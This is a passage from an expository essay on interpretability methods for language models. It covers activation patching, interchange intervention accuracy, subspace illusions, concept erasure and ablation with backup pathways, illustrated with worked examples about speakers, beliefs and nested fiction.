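The experimenter needs a *base* text, in which she will intervene, and a *source* text, which supplies the activation. She then takes four steps:

1. She runs the model on the source text and saves the activation at a chosen token and layer.
2. She runs the model on the base text and notes its answer.
3. She runs it on the base text again and replaces the activation at the matching token and layer with the saved one.
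4. She lets the model finish and compares the new answer with the two original ones.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines the patched run in the same way. The model computes its activations in the usual order, uses the inserted value at the patched location, and then computes the rest. The patch can therefore affect later layers at the same token and, through attention, all later tokens. Earlier tokens keep their activations from the base text, so the model can still look up facts there.

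One swap may succeed by luck, so experimenters repeat it over many pairs of texts and compare the results with a hypothesis. The hypothesis takes the form of a simple algorithm with a variable V, for example "work out who is speaking, then look up where that person lives", where V is the speaker. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the patched model and the altered algorithm give the same answer. In a notation close to that of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026),

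IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ M(b | h ← h(s)) = A(b | V ← V(s)) ]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base text b and a source text s. M is the model's answer on b with the activation h copied from s. A is the algorithm's answer on b with V set to its value on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

IIA can be misleadingly high if the algorithm often predicts no change. Suppose V has the same value in both texts in 50 of 100 pairs. A patch that does nothing would then score 50%. The most informative pairs are those where the algorithm predicts a *recombined answer*, one that neither original run produced and that follows only if the patch transferred V.

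### Coffee, beer and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) obtained such answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters work in a busy restaurant, and each fills an opaque container with a different drink without seeing what the other does. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds. It answered 95.7% of these questions correctly, and the team used only stories for which it answered correctly.

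In one example, the base story mentions coffee and beer, and the correct answer is coffee. The source story reverses the order of the characters and their containers and uses new drinks. Its correct answer is tea, which occupies the same position as beer in the base story. The team copied the whole activation at the colon just before the answer, one layer at a time.

| Layers at which the patch worked | Answer after patching | What the patch transferred |
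|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | Which drink in the story to report |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

Both effects occurred with a probability close to 1 over 80 samples. The second effect is weak evidence about how the model tracks beliefs, because after layer 56 the activation already contains the answer from the source run. Copying that activation would change any model's output, however the model reached its answer.

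"Beer" is different because the source story doesn't contain the word, and the base run answered "coffee". The patched activation must have held what Prakash and colleagues call a pointer, which selects one of the drinks in whichever story the model is processing. The model then used the pointer to retrieve a drink from the base story, probably between layers 52 and 56.

They explain the process with *ordering IDs*, internal labels for whether a character, container or drink came first or second. As the model reads the story, it gathers the labels of each character and container at the token for the corresponding drink. It then copies the labels of the character and container named in the question to the last token. Attention matches these copies with the ones at the drink's token and retrieves the drink's label. A second match uses that label to retrieve the word "beer" or "coffee". They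 call each of these steps a *lookback*.

Another experiment supports the idea that the labels concern order. The source story had the same characters, containers and drinks as the base story, but its two sentences were reversed. The team gave each drink word the activation of the same word from the other story. Each drink still belonged to the same person, but its labels now marked it as second instead of first, or the reverse. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 made the model name the wrong drink. The words were the same, so the change in the answer must have come from their order.

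The stories are about what characters know, and nobody in them speaks. The pointer in layers 34 to 52 also selects a drink rather than a person, because the model has already identified whose drink to report by then. Each story has only two drinks, so a patch that only ruled out "coffee" could also produce "beer", although the switch to "tea" at later layers makes this less likely. Parts of the analysis also held for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and for another set of stories.

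### Questions moved from one story to another

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found recombined answers in a much wider range of models. They built 15 sets of tasks, from questions about stories to computer code, in which the model must retrieve an item from a text. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%.

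Suppose the source text asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the base text asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. Patching the last token's activation from the source into the base at the right layer makes the model answer "Paris", which answers the source's question using the base story. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 did not change the base answer, and patches after layer 27 made the model give the source answer. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model answered the source's question about the base story as accurately as it normally answers questions. The same pattern appeared in 98 of the 106 pairs of model and task.

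The patch even worked when the question came before the story in one text and after it in the other. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the activation represents the question's meaning, not its wording. The patched activation could also override misleading words nearby. When they added distracting passages, Pythia-12b gave unrelated answers and its accuracy was 15.5%. Patching in the question's activation from a single trusted text raised accuracy to 97.5%.

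In Pythia-2.8b, however, some individual attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) helped produce the answer only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. So a model can have one general state for "report the city" and still depend on superficial details when it carries out the request.

### Personas that differ by one word

Patching between personas has so far produced weaker evidence. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told small Llama and Qwen models to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student". The personas differed by one word, and the models gave the correct answer a probability only about 0.003 lower with negatively described personas than with positively described ones.

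For each pair of personas, they selected questions that the first answered correctly and the second incorrectly. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the first persona's run into the second's and measured

Δ = (change in the correct answer's logit) − (average change over all four answers)

In Llama 3.2 1B, patching MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. Patching the first MLP layer only at the persona word worked almost as well as patching it at every token. These results suggest that early MLP layers build a richer representation of the persona, which attention layers then use.

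This early in the network, however, replacing the MLP's output at "good" with its output at "bad" is close to replacing the word itself. The measure also can't distinguish a transferred persona from a copied preference for answer C, because both texts ask the same question. It would help to use different questions, for example by patching from "You are a nurse. What do you drink?" into "You are a pirate. Where do you work?" at a token after the persona's name. If the model then answered "in a hospital", it would have combined the nurse persona with the question about work.

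### Ana and Ben with a second pair of speakers

For speakers, the two texts might be:

- **Base:** Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo. Ana said, "I am going home now."
- **Source:** Carl lives in Cairo and Dora lives in Rome. Dora said, "I am going home now."

The experimenter copies the activations on the quoted words from the source prompt into the base prompt, then asks the model which city the speaker is going to. The quoted words are the same in both prompts, but the speaker's name comes before them, so their activations can contain information about who is speaking.

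| Answer | Most direct explanation |
|---|---|
| Lima | The patch did not transfer the speaker, or the model did not use what it transferred |
| Rome | The patch copied the source's answer |
| Oslo | The patch transferred "the second person is speaking" |
| Cairo, or nonsense | The patch brought in other material or damaged the computation |

"Oslo" is the recombined answer. Neither run produced it, and the source text doesn't mention Oslo. But a patch that only made "Lima" less likely could also produce "Oslo", because it is the only other city in the base text. The experimenter should therefore repeat the swap from a source in which Carl speaks. Carl comes first, as Ana does, so the answer should stay "Lima".

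She should also check that the patch transferred a speaker and not just "the second city". Suppose the base text adds, "The nurse is Ben and the pilot is Ana." When asked for the speaker's job, the model should answer "nurse" if the patch made Ben, the second person, the speaker, but "pilot" if it transferred only a pointer to the second item in a list. For this check, patching the quoted words is better than patching the last token, because the quoted words come before the question and their activations can't depend on whether it asks for a city.

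Even a true speaker variable might identify people by name instead of by order. In that case the patch would bring in "Dora", who has no home in the base text, and the result might be "Lima" or nonsense. A design with three people and shared names separates the two:

- **Base:** Ana lives in Lima, Ben lives in Oslo and Eva lives in Quito. Ana said, "I am going home now."
- **Source:** Ana lives in Cairo, Eva lives in Rome and Ben lives in Delhi. Eva said, "I am going home now."

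Eva is second in the source and third in the base. The model should answer "Oslo" if the patch transfers her place in the order and "Quito" if it transfers her name. "Lima" and "Rome" mean the same as before. The results of Prakash and colleagues make a code based on order plausible, but they don't show whether models use one for speakers.

### Several mechanisms at once

A model may follow a binding between a person and a word on one occasion and the nearest word on another. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, designed sentences in which the possible mechanisms predict different answers. A text on the same pattern is:

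*The technician mentioned that they needed a rest. The customer was cheerful because she had won a prize. The technician then announced that ___ had fixed the printer.*

The model should output "they" if it has bound the technician to a pronoun, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relies on stereotypes about technicians.

The team applied *distributed alignment search* to six models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The method learns a rotation of the activation space to find a few directions whose values, when copied from a source text into a base text, make the model give the answer that a given mechanism predicts. It found directions for all three mechanisms in every model, with an IIA between 0.60 and 1.00 at the best layer. Some scores are hard to interpret because two mechanisms can predict the same pronoun on part of the data.

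The team therefore tested each set of directions on data built to isolate the other mechanisms. The recency directions behaved differently from the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, their IIA was 0.99 on the data that isolates recency and 0.00 on the data that isolates stereotypes. The binding and stereotype directions tended to succeed and fail together, perhaps because both connect a pronoun to an occupation.

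Trinley and colleagues then predicted the models' pronoun probabilities from a weighted mixture of the three mechanisms. Across ten models, the predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 to the real probabilities, where 1 means identical. They describe this as explaining 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the figures measure similarity between probabilities, not the share of pronouns predicted correctly. High scores are also easy to get on this measure, since binding alone scored between 0.700 and 0.980. Leaving binding out of the mixture lowered the score by at most 0.024 and raised it in some models.

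These models, then, do bind a person to a pronoun, but the binding adds little to what recency and stereotype predict. If speakers work similarly, the swap with Ana and Ben will produce a mixture of answers. Reporting only how often the model said "Oslo" would not show whether the remaining answers were "Lima", as would happen if a cue outweighed the transferred state, or "Rome".

### Swaps between levels of fiction

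The same reasoning applies to the text about skies. In the base text, the sky is blue in the conversation, green in the novel and red in the play. In the source text, it is grey, purple and gold respectively. Both texts contain the sentence "She looked up at the sky", which is part of the novel in the base and part of the play in the source. The experimenter copies the activation at "sky" from the source into the base and asks the model what colour she saw. "Green" means no visible transfer, "gold" means a copied answer, and "red" is the recombined answer, with the level of fiction taken from the source and the colour from the base.

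"Red" would not yet show that the model represents depth. It is also the last colour in the list and the colour of the only play. Changing the order of the colours can rule out the first of these. To separate depth from the identity of the story, each text needs two novels at level 1, and each novel needs its own play at level 2:

| | First novel | Play in the first novel | Second novel | Play in the second novel |
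|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Green | Red | Yellow | Orange |
| Source | Purple | Gold | White | Pink |

The base sentence is still set in the first novel. The experimenter now takes the source sentence from two different places:

| What the patch transfers | Answer if the source is the second novel | Answer if the source is the play in the second novel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Green | Green |
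| The source's answer | White | Pink |
| Depth alone | Green | Red |
| Which story it is | Yellow | Orange |

A model with a separate variable for depth should answer "green" in the first case and "red" in the second. The experiment needs both cases because the model would also answer "green" in the first if the patch had no effect.

Distinguishing depth from genre requires a further change. Suppose the base novel contains a film with a red sky instead of a play, and the people in the conversation also go to see a play with a yellow sky. The source sentence is again set in a play inside a novel. The model should answer "red" if the patch transfers depth, because the film is at level 2, and "yellow" if it transfers "in a play".

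The experiment could use a character's dream instead of the film. A dream has its own world, but nobody tells it as a story, so this version would show whether the model's variable covers imagined worlds in general or only those told as stories. If the swap failed with a dream, the model could still have a variable for levels of fiction.

No published experiment appears to have swapped activations between depths of nested fiction. The nearest work, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, scores texts for how strongly they present agents, sequences of events and an imaginable world, and deletes components that correlate with the average of the three scores. A story and a story inside it could have the same score. The design above also requires the model to first answer questions about all these skies correctly without any patch.

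### Why a swap without effect proves little

If the patched model still answers "Lima", it may lack a speaker variable, or it may have one that the patch failed to replace. The words "Ana said" are still in the base text and their activations are unchanged, so the model can attend to them when it processes the question and recompute the speaker from them. The patched activation would then encode "the second person is speaking" without affecting the answer.

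Prakash and colleagues ran into this problem when they patched activations from a story with the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" into one where he could not. Patching the activations of that sentence worked between layers 10 and 23. Patching those of the later tokens, which include the question, worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch had the predicted effect. An experimenter who had looked only at those layers might have concluded that the model didn't represent visibility there.

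Patching both places at once worked at every layer from 10 onwards. The team's explanation is that the model keeps one copy of a label at the sentence and another at the later tokens, and attention has to match the two, so replacing only one copy leaves a mismatch. Elsewhere they had to change only one copy. Swapping activations at the characters and containers changed the answer only if they kept the activations at the drinks fixed, since otherwise both copies changed together and still matched.

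The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* indicates that models retrieve facts redundantly. If so, facts from training may be just as hard to override with one patch. For Ana and Ben, the experimenter should therefore also patch the speaker's name, the quoted words and the later tokens in different combinations. She can't patch everything, because that reproduces the source run and gives "Rome".

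### Directions that work through dormant pathways

Many experimenters also want to know which part of an activation matters. Like Li and colleagues, they copy only its value along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

h_base ← h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that swapping part of an activation can change the answer as predicted even if the model never uses the swapped information. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has only two numbers. The first is −1 when the first person speaks and +1 when the second person does, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number would push the answer towards the second city, but it is always 0 in ordinary text.

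The base activation is then (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Suppose the experimenter patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Oslo". The patch changes the answer because the first number differs between speakers and the second affects the output, although the model itself never connects the two. Swapping the whole activation would have given (1, 0), and the model would still have answered "Lima".

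Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They searched for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the layer's whole activation slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the other name.

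Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all later computation has to pass through, and checking results by other means. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of their paper, also co-wrote a critical response. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that the test for an illusion also rejects sound explanations. In their example, a tiny network copies its input through one of three units. Makelov and colleagues regard that unit as the genuine carrier of the input, yet removing the part of its direction that the next weights map to zero cuts the effect of patching it by 80%. For instance, if a full patch should change the output from 1 to 5, the reduced patch changes it only to 1.8.

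Wu and colleagues also note that the suspicious MLP direction had an IIA of only about 4%, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They would have concluded from such a score that the search had found nothing. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted a new direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and that experimenters should test directions on examples not used to fit them.

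The dispute is partly about whether "illusion" is the right word, since the two groups' measurements in GPT-2 are similar. Both found a strong effect in the residual stream (IIAs of about 75% and 70%) and almost none in the MLP layer. Swapping whole activations is still a useful check, because it would have revealed the problem in the two-number example, but it doesn't replace the other checks, since a swap can fail for the reasons described earlier. Prakash and colleagues got their "beer" result by swapping whole activations in the residual stream, so the illusion objection doesn't affect it. The objection applies more to their further finding that 20 of the activation's 8,192 dimensions were enough to transfer the pointer.

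### Alignment maps that fit anything

Distributed alignment search learns a rotation, which is a simple *alignment map*, a reversible function between the activation and the variables of the hypothesis. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

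A flexible enough map reached an IIA of 100% on sentences like the one about Mary and John, even in models with random weights, which have learned nothing. So a perfect score can come from the map instead of the model. Rotations had less of this problem. They approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with its performance on the task. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training.

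One response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. But linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the false rule that "man" takes the verb "is" and "woman" takes "are". A model may have one direction that separates men from women and another that changes the verb from singular to plural. A linear map can combine the two, and swapping activations along the combined direction makes the model appear to follow the rule.

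This resembles the problem Makelov and colleagues described, but here the direction that changes the output is active in ordinary text. Distributed alignment search found such spurious features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The researchers conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model's computation. In the example of Ana and Ben, a map could combine a direction for the name nearest to "I" with one that moves the answer from the first city to the second.

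An experimenter who trains a map on Ana and Ben should therefore test it on new names, new cities and sentences in which the nearest name is the listener's. She can also swap whole activations without a map, as Variengien and Winsor did. Their recombined answers can't come from a fitted map because they didn't fit one.

### States that no text would produce

Swapping whole activations still puts the model in a state that no text could produce, even though each activation came from a real text. After the patch, the quoted words have activations from a text in which Dora speaks, but the words before them name Ana as the speaker. The model's response might therefore reveal little about how it normally works.

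Small differences between the texts reduce the risk, which is why Poonia and Jain changed one word. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares the size of an edit with the size of the changes that swaps between real texts produce. But even a small edit can produce a state that never occurs. In the two-number example, the misleading patch did so by moving the base activation only about 1.4 units, while the real activations were 2 units apart.

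*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* argues that a patch can change behaviour in an orderly way only if activations have a systematic structure, and that performance should otherwise collapse. A sensible recombined answer is therefore some evidence of such structure. For Ana and Ben, the experimenter can also write "Ben said" in the base text and compare the patched run with this natural one. If the patch made Ben the speaker, the later activations should move towards those in the natural run, and the answers to questions about the speaker's home, job and name should all match that run's answers.

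## Removing a representation to see what fails

Steering and patching change the information about the speaker in a model's activations, while removal deletes it. Removal is the most direct test of Harding's condition on use, but only if the experimenter removes all of that information and little else, and both are hard.

### Switching off components and erasing directions

*Ablation* switches off a part of the model, such as an attention head or an MLP neuron. The experimenter replaces that part's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text, and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

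*Concept erasure* starts from a property instead of a part. The experimenter finds the direction that separates, say, Ana's activations from Ben's, and deletes it whichever components wrote it. For a direction v of length 1, the simplest version is a projection:

h ← h − (v · h) v

Suppose activations have two numbers and average (3, 4) when Ben speaks and (−3, −4) when Ana does. The unit vector pointing from Ana's average to Ben's is v = (0.6, 0.8). If h is one of Ben's activations, (4, 2), then v · h = 4, so the projection subtracts 4v = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2). One of Ana's activations, (−2, −5), becomes (1.12, −0.84). After the projection, every activation lies on one line at right angles to v, and both speakers' activations average (0, 0).

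*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes fail if and only if the averages are equal. A linear probe's average score depends only on the average activation, so if the averages match, no linear probe achieves a lower loss than one that ignores the activation. The paper's method, also called LEACE, equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the activations. It moves each activation along the line between the averages, as in the example, but the distance also depends on how the numbers vary together.

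Nonlinear probes can still succeed. If a number is always 0 when Ana speaks, and is −1 or 1 equally often when Ben does, both speakers' averages are 0, but squaring the number identifies the speaker every time. A language model's MLP layers are also nonlinear, so they might use information that a linear probe can't detect. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that nonlinear erasers remove more in practice but offer limited guarantees that the property is gone. The guarantee for their own method requires conditions that real training may not reach.

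### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT, an early language model, needs the grammatical information that probes find in it. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time without erasure.

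| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Word class (noun, verb and so on) | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the phrase result alone fits the idle-information hypothesis at that point in the model, though BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer.

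The figures for grammatical relations are much less informative because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a model can hardly work after losing that many, whichever they are. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted erasure. They also tried LEACE and a simpler projection based on averages, which remove only one direction per label. Erasing word class lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 90.18% with LEACE and to 86.87% with the simpler projection, while random removal left it at about 94%. This suggests that BERT does use word class, but probably less than the original drop of 32 points suggested.

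### What erasure leaves behind and what it takes along

LEACE's guarantee covers the activations used to fit it and may not hold for new ones. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) erased seven persona traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. On unseen activations, the average accuracy of freshly trained probes fell from 89.3% to 66.3%, where chance is 50%. Removing a random direction did not change accuracy. The researchers generated no text after the erasure, so its effect on the personas is unknown. Unchanged behaviour could have meant either that the models do not use the representation of a trait or that they used what remained of it.

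Erasure can also take too much. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is unavoidable when two properties go together. Suppose that 80% of the stories in a collection, but only 20% of the factual accounts, are written like fairy tales. The experimenter erases level within each style, so that stories and accounts in the same style have the same average activation. Over the whole collection, the averages still differ:

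(average for stories) − (average for accounts) = (0.8 − 0.2) × (average for fairy-tale style − average for plain style)

A linear probe can therefore still predict the level. To prevent this, a researcher has to make the two styles' averages equal as well, which removes the information about style that linear probes could use. If she equalises the averages for level but keeps the style, some information about level must survive within the styles. He and colleagues found such leftover information in all four vision models they tested on photographs of faces. The conflict doesn't arise if the texts combine each level with each style equally often, because level and style are then uncorrelated.

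The effect of erasing a concept can depend on the layer, even when the erasure is fairly selective. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase three concepts from BERT, and the erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that their effects were specific to the concept. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers raised accuracy.

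### Removing what follows narrative

The removal study most relevant to fiction is *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, by David Yiyang Liu and colleagues. They searched GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components that are more active on more story-like texts. Three other language models scored 13,530 short texts from 1 to 5 on each of three aspects of narrative (agents, events and world). The researchers selected every attention head, neuron and sparse autoencoder feature whose activity had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the average score.

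They then removed each set of components as a whole by setting the outputs of heads and neurons to zero and subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream. They measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token on 394 other texts, which people had scored. The table shows how strongly this added loss correlated with the story score.

| Removed | GPT-2-Small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
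|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Neurons | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Random sets of the same sizes | −0.04 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.04 |

Removing attention heads has little effect, but only 2, 3 and 28 heads met the threshold, compared with hundreds or thousands of neurons and features.

The high correlations are less surprising given how the team chose the components. They are the ones most active on stories, so removing them changes the activations more on stories than on contracts or scientific abstracts. A larger change would tend to do more damage whatever the components represent. The random sets contain the same number of components but don't share this pattern of activity. A stricter control would subtract a random vector at each token, equal in size to the contribution removed there.

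The effects on what the models write are harder to explain this way. The team gave Gemma and Llama 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation of the same topic. Removing the agency features lowered the agency score of the output by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random sets of features. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features still wrote sensibly about bicycles but did not tell a story. Its output began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience."

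About 13% of Gemma's texts and 14% of Llama's were nearly empty or stuck in a loop, roughly twice the rate after random removal. Excluding these texts changed the results by at most 0.11 points.

The team also ran several standard tests. Here are the percentage points of accuracy lost after removing the features, with the loss for random sets in brackets:

| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a short English story | 11.6 (2.6) | 7.1 (0.7) |
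| Questions about stories from personal blogs | 6.2 (3.4) | 2.0 (0.4) |
| Science quiz | 0.5 (3.1) | 0.5 (0.2) |

Removing the features impaired story completion far more than the quiz, but the tests differ in format. In story completion the model compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, while in the quiz it picks a letter. The questions about blogs also use letters, so they are a fairer comparison with the quiz. On those questions, removing the features still did more damage than removing random sets, but only by 2.8 points in Gemma and 1.6 in Llama. In other languages, removing the features clearly impaired story completion in Gemma but not in Llama.

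Together, these results suggest that the models use something tied to narrative, though part of it may be a surface cue. One of the Gemma features most closely correlated with the story score was automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings", and similar features appeared in the other two models.

Being story-like is also different from being fictional. The study's narrative genres include memoirs, biographies and histories, which report real events and so add no level of fiction. An invented encyclopedia entry about an invented country is fictional but would score low. The scores also can't distinguish a story from another story told inside it.

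### A removal test for levels of fiction

To show that a model uses its representation of the level of fiction, removing that representation has to make the model worse at questions that depend on the level, but not at comparable questions about the same story. The text about the blue, green and red skies can supply both kinds if it also mentions that a spectator at the play has a yellow coat and the lead actor a white one, since the model can answer questions about the coats without tracking the level.

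| Question | Intact model | After removing the level |
|---|---|---|
| The reader closes the novel and looks up. What colour is the sky? | Blue | Blue, green or red |
| The spectator leaves the theatre and looks up. What colour is the sky? | Green | Blue, green or red |
| What colour is the spectator's coat? | Yellow | Yellow |
| What colour is the actor's coat? | White | White |

All four questions ask for a colour from the text, so a model that can no longer retrieve colours will fail on all of them. An answer such as "purple" or "yellow" to a question about the sky would also point to other damage, as "Paris" would in the example of Ana and Ben.

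The questions about the sky don't name the level, because if one asked for the colour of the sky "in the play", the model could find the word "play" in the text and read off the colour next to it. The questions about coats and skies also need to be about equally hard for the intact model, since almost any disturbance affects harder questions first. A useful comparison is to erase the model's representation of who owns what, which should impair its answers about coats but not about skies.

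Research on beliefs already uses similarly matched questions. *Mechanist* (2026) tells a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey, and asks both where the final is and where James thinks it is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes where a model holds a value from the mechanism that selects between belief and reality. If fiction works the same way, removing the slot that holds the colour would disrupt every answer, while removing the selector would disrupt only the answers about the sky. No one appears to have published a removal experiment on nested fiction.

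### How backup pathways hide a dependence

If a model's answers stay the same after an experimenter removes a representation, the model may still have depended on that representation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers remove one attention layer, another can compensate by increasing its effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in GPT-2 Small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three attention heads help the model produce the right name, "Mary". Removing all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To find such backups, they removed each remaining head once with the main heads in place and once without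 them, and looked for heads whose removal had a larger effect when the main heads were missing. This recovered the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the compensating parts were dormant. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the signal from one or two main neurons gradually instead of deleting it. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a signal that favours neither answer and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. Between 1 and −1, a later component's support for the right answer followed a nearly straight line:

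E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's support when λ is 0. Of the 81 later components tested, 52 had a reliably negative γ. Such a component always counteracts the main neurons, so weakening the neurons' signal also weakens the counteracting effect, which looks like repair.

On either account, a representation can contribute a lot even if removing it reduces accuracy only slightly. Ahmad and colleagues' scale also shows a problem with ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron's output to zero. A neuron's neutral value is rarely zero, so this may leave part of the signal in place or even reverse it. To remove the signal from a neuron that distinguishes Ana from Ben, the experimenter should set its output halfway between its values in two texts that differ only in who is speaking.

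Two complete copies of the speaker would be harder still to detect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any single carrier of some information changes the answer, even though the model can do without any one of them. Some researchers therefore search for a backup after the removal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted the circuit it had identified in each of four models, repeated the search on what remained and found almost nothing. The paper cautions that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

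After a speaker or level of fiction is erased, the model can recover it through attention to words in the text such as "said Ben". Elazar and colleagues saw this sort of recovery in BERT. When they erased word class at any one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* proposes erasing the property at every layer in turn, which blocks this recovery, at least for linear information, but disturbs the model more.

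### How damage imitates a dependence

Failure after removal can also mislead, because a damaged model fails at many things. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often put activations in states that ordinary text doesn't produce. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate dormant pathways like those Makelov and colleagues described. Tests of nested fiction are especially prone to this problem, since questions about a play inside a novel are probably among the first that a slightly damaged model gets wrong.

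Elazar and colleagues also checked whether erasing a property from BERT had destroyed other information. After the erasure, they gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the layer that predicts words. Accuracy returned to 97% for word class but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information as well.

For levels of fiction, the experimenter could do this without retraining. After the erasure, she adds back the average difference for the correct level and asks about the sky again. This should not repair the earlier failures if they came from general damage. She can also add the difference for the wrong level. If the model uses the level, it should then give the colour of the sky at the wrong level, and its answers about the coats should stay the same.

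## Reading the kinds of evidence together

A model can pass one kind of test and fail another. Two studies from 2026 found large gaps between what a model's activations contain and what its answers reflect. One looked at the social group of a simulated person, and the other at whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Both properties are facts about whose words a text contains, though neither is quite the same as the speaker. Similar gaps could occur for speakers.

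### A map of social groups that the answers barely reflect

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by describing a person in the prompt and asking for that person's opinion. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether Mistral-7B represents how social groups differ and whether its answers depend on that representation.

The study covers 169 groups with two attributes each, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. Robbani measured two distances between every two groups of the same kind. One is how differently the groups answered real surveys by Pew, a US research organisation. The other is how far apart the model's activations are after prompts that state the two identities. The match between them is a rank correlation:

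ρ = Spearman(survey distances, activation distances)

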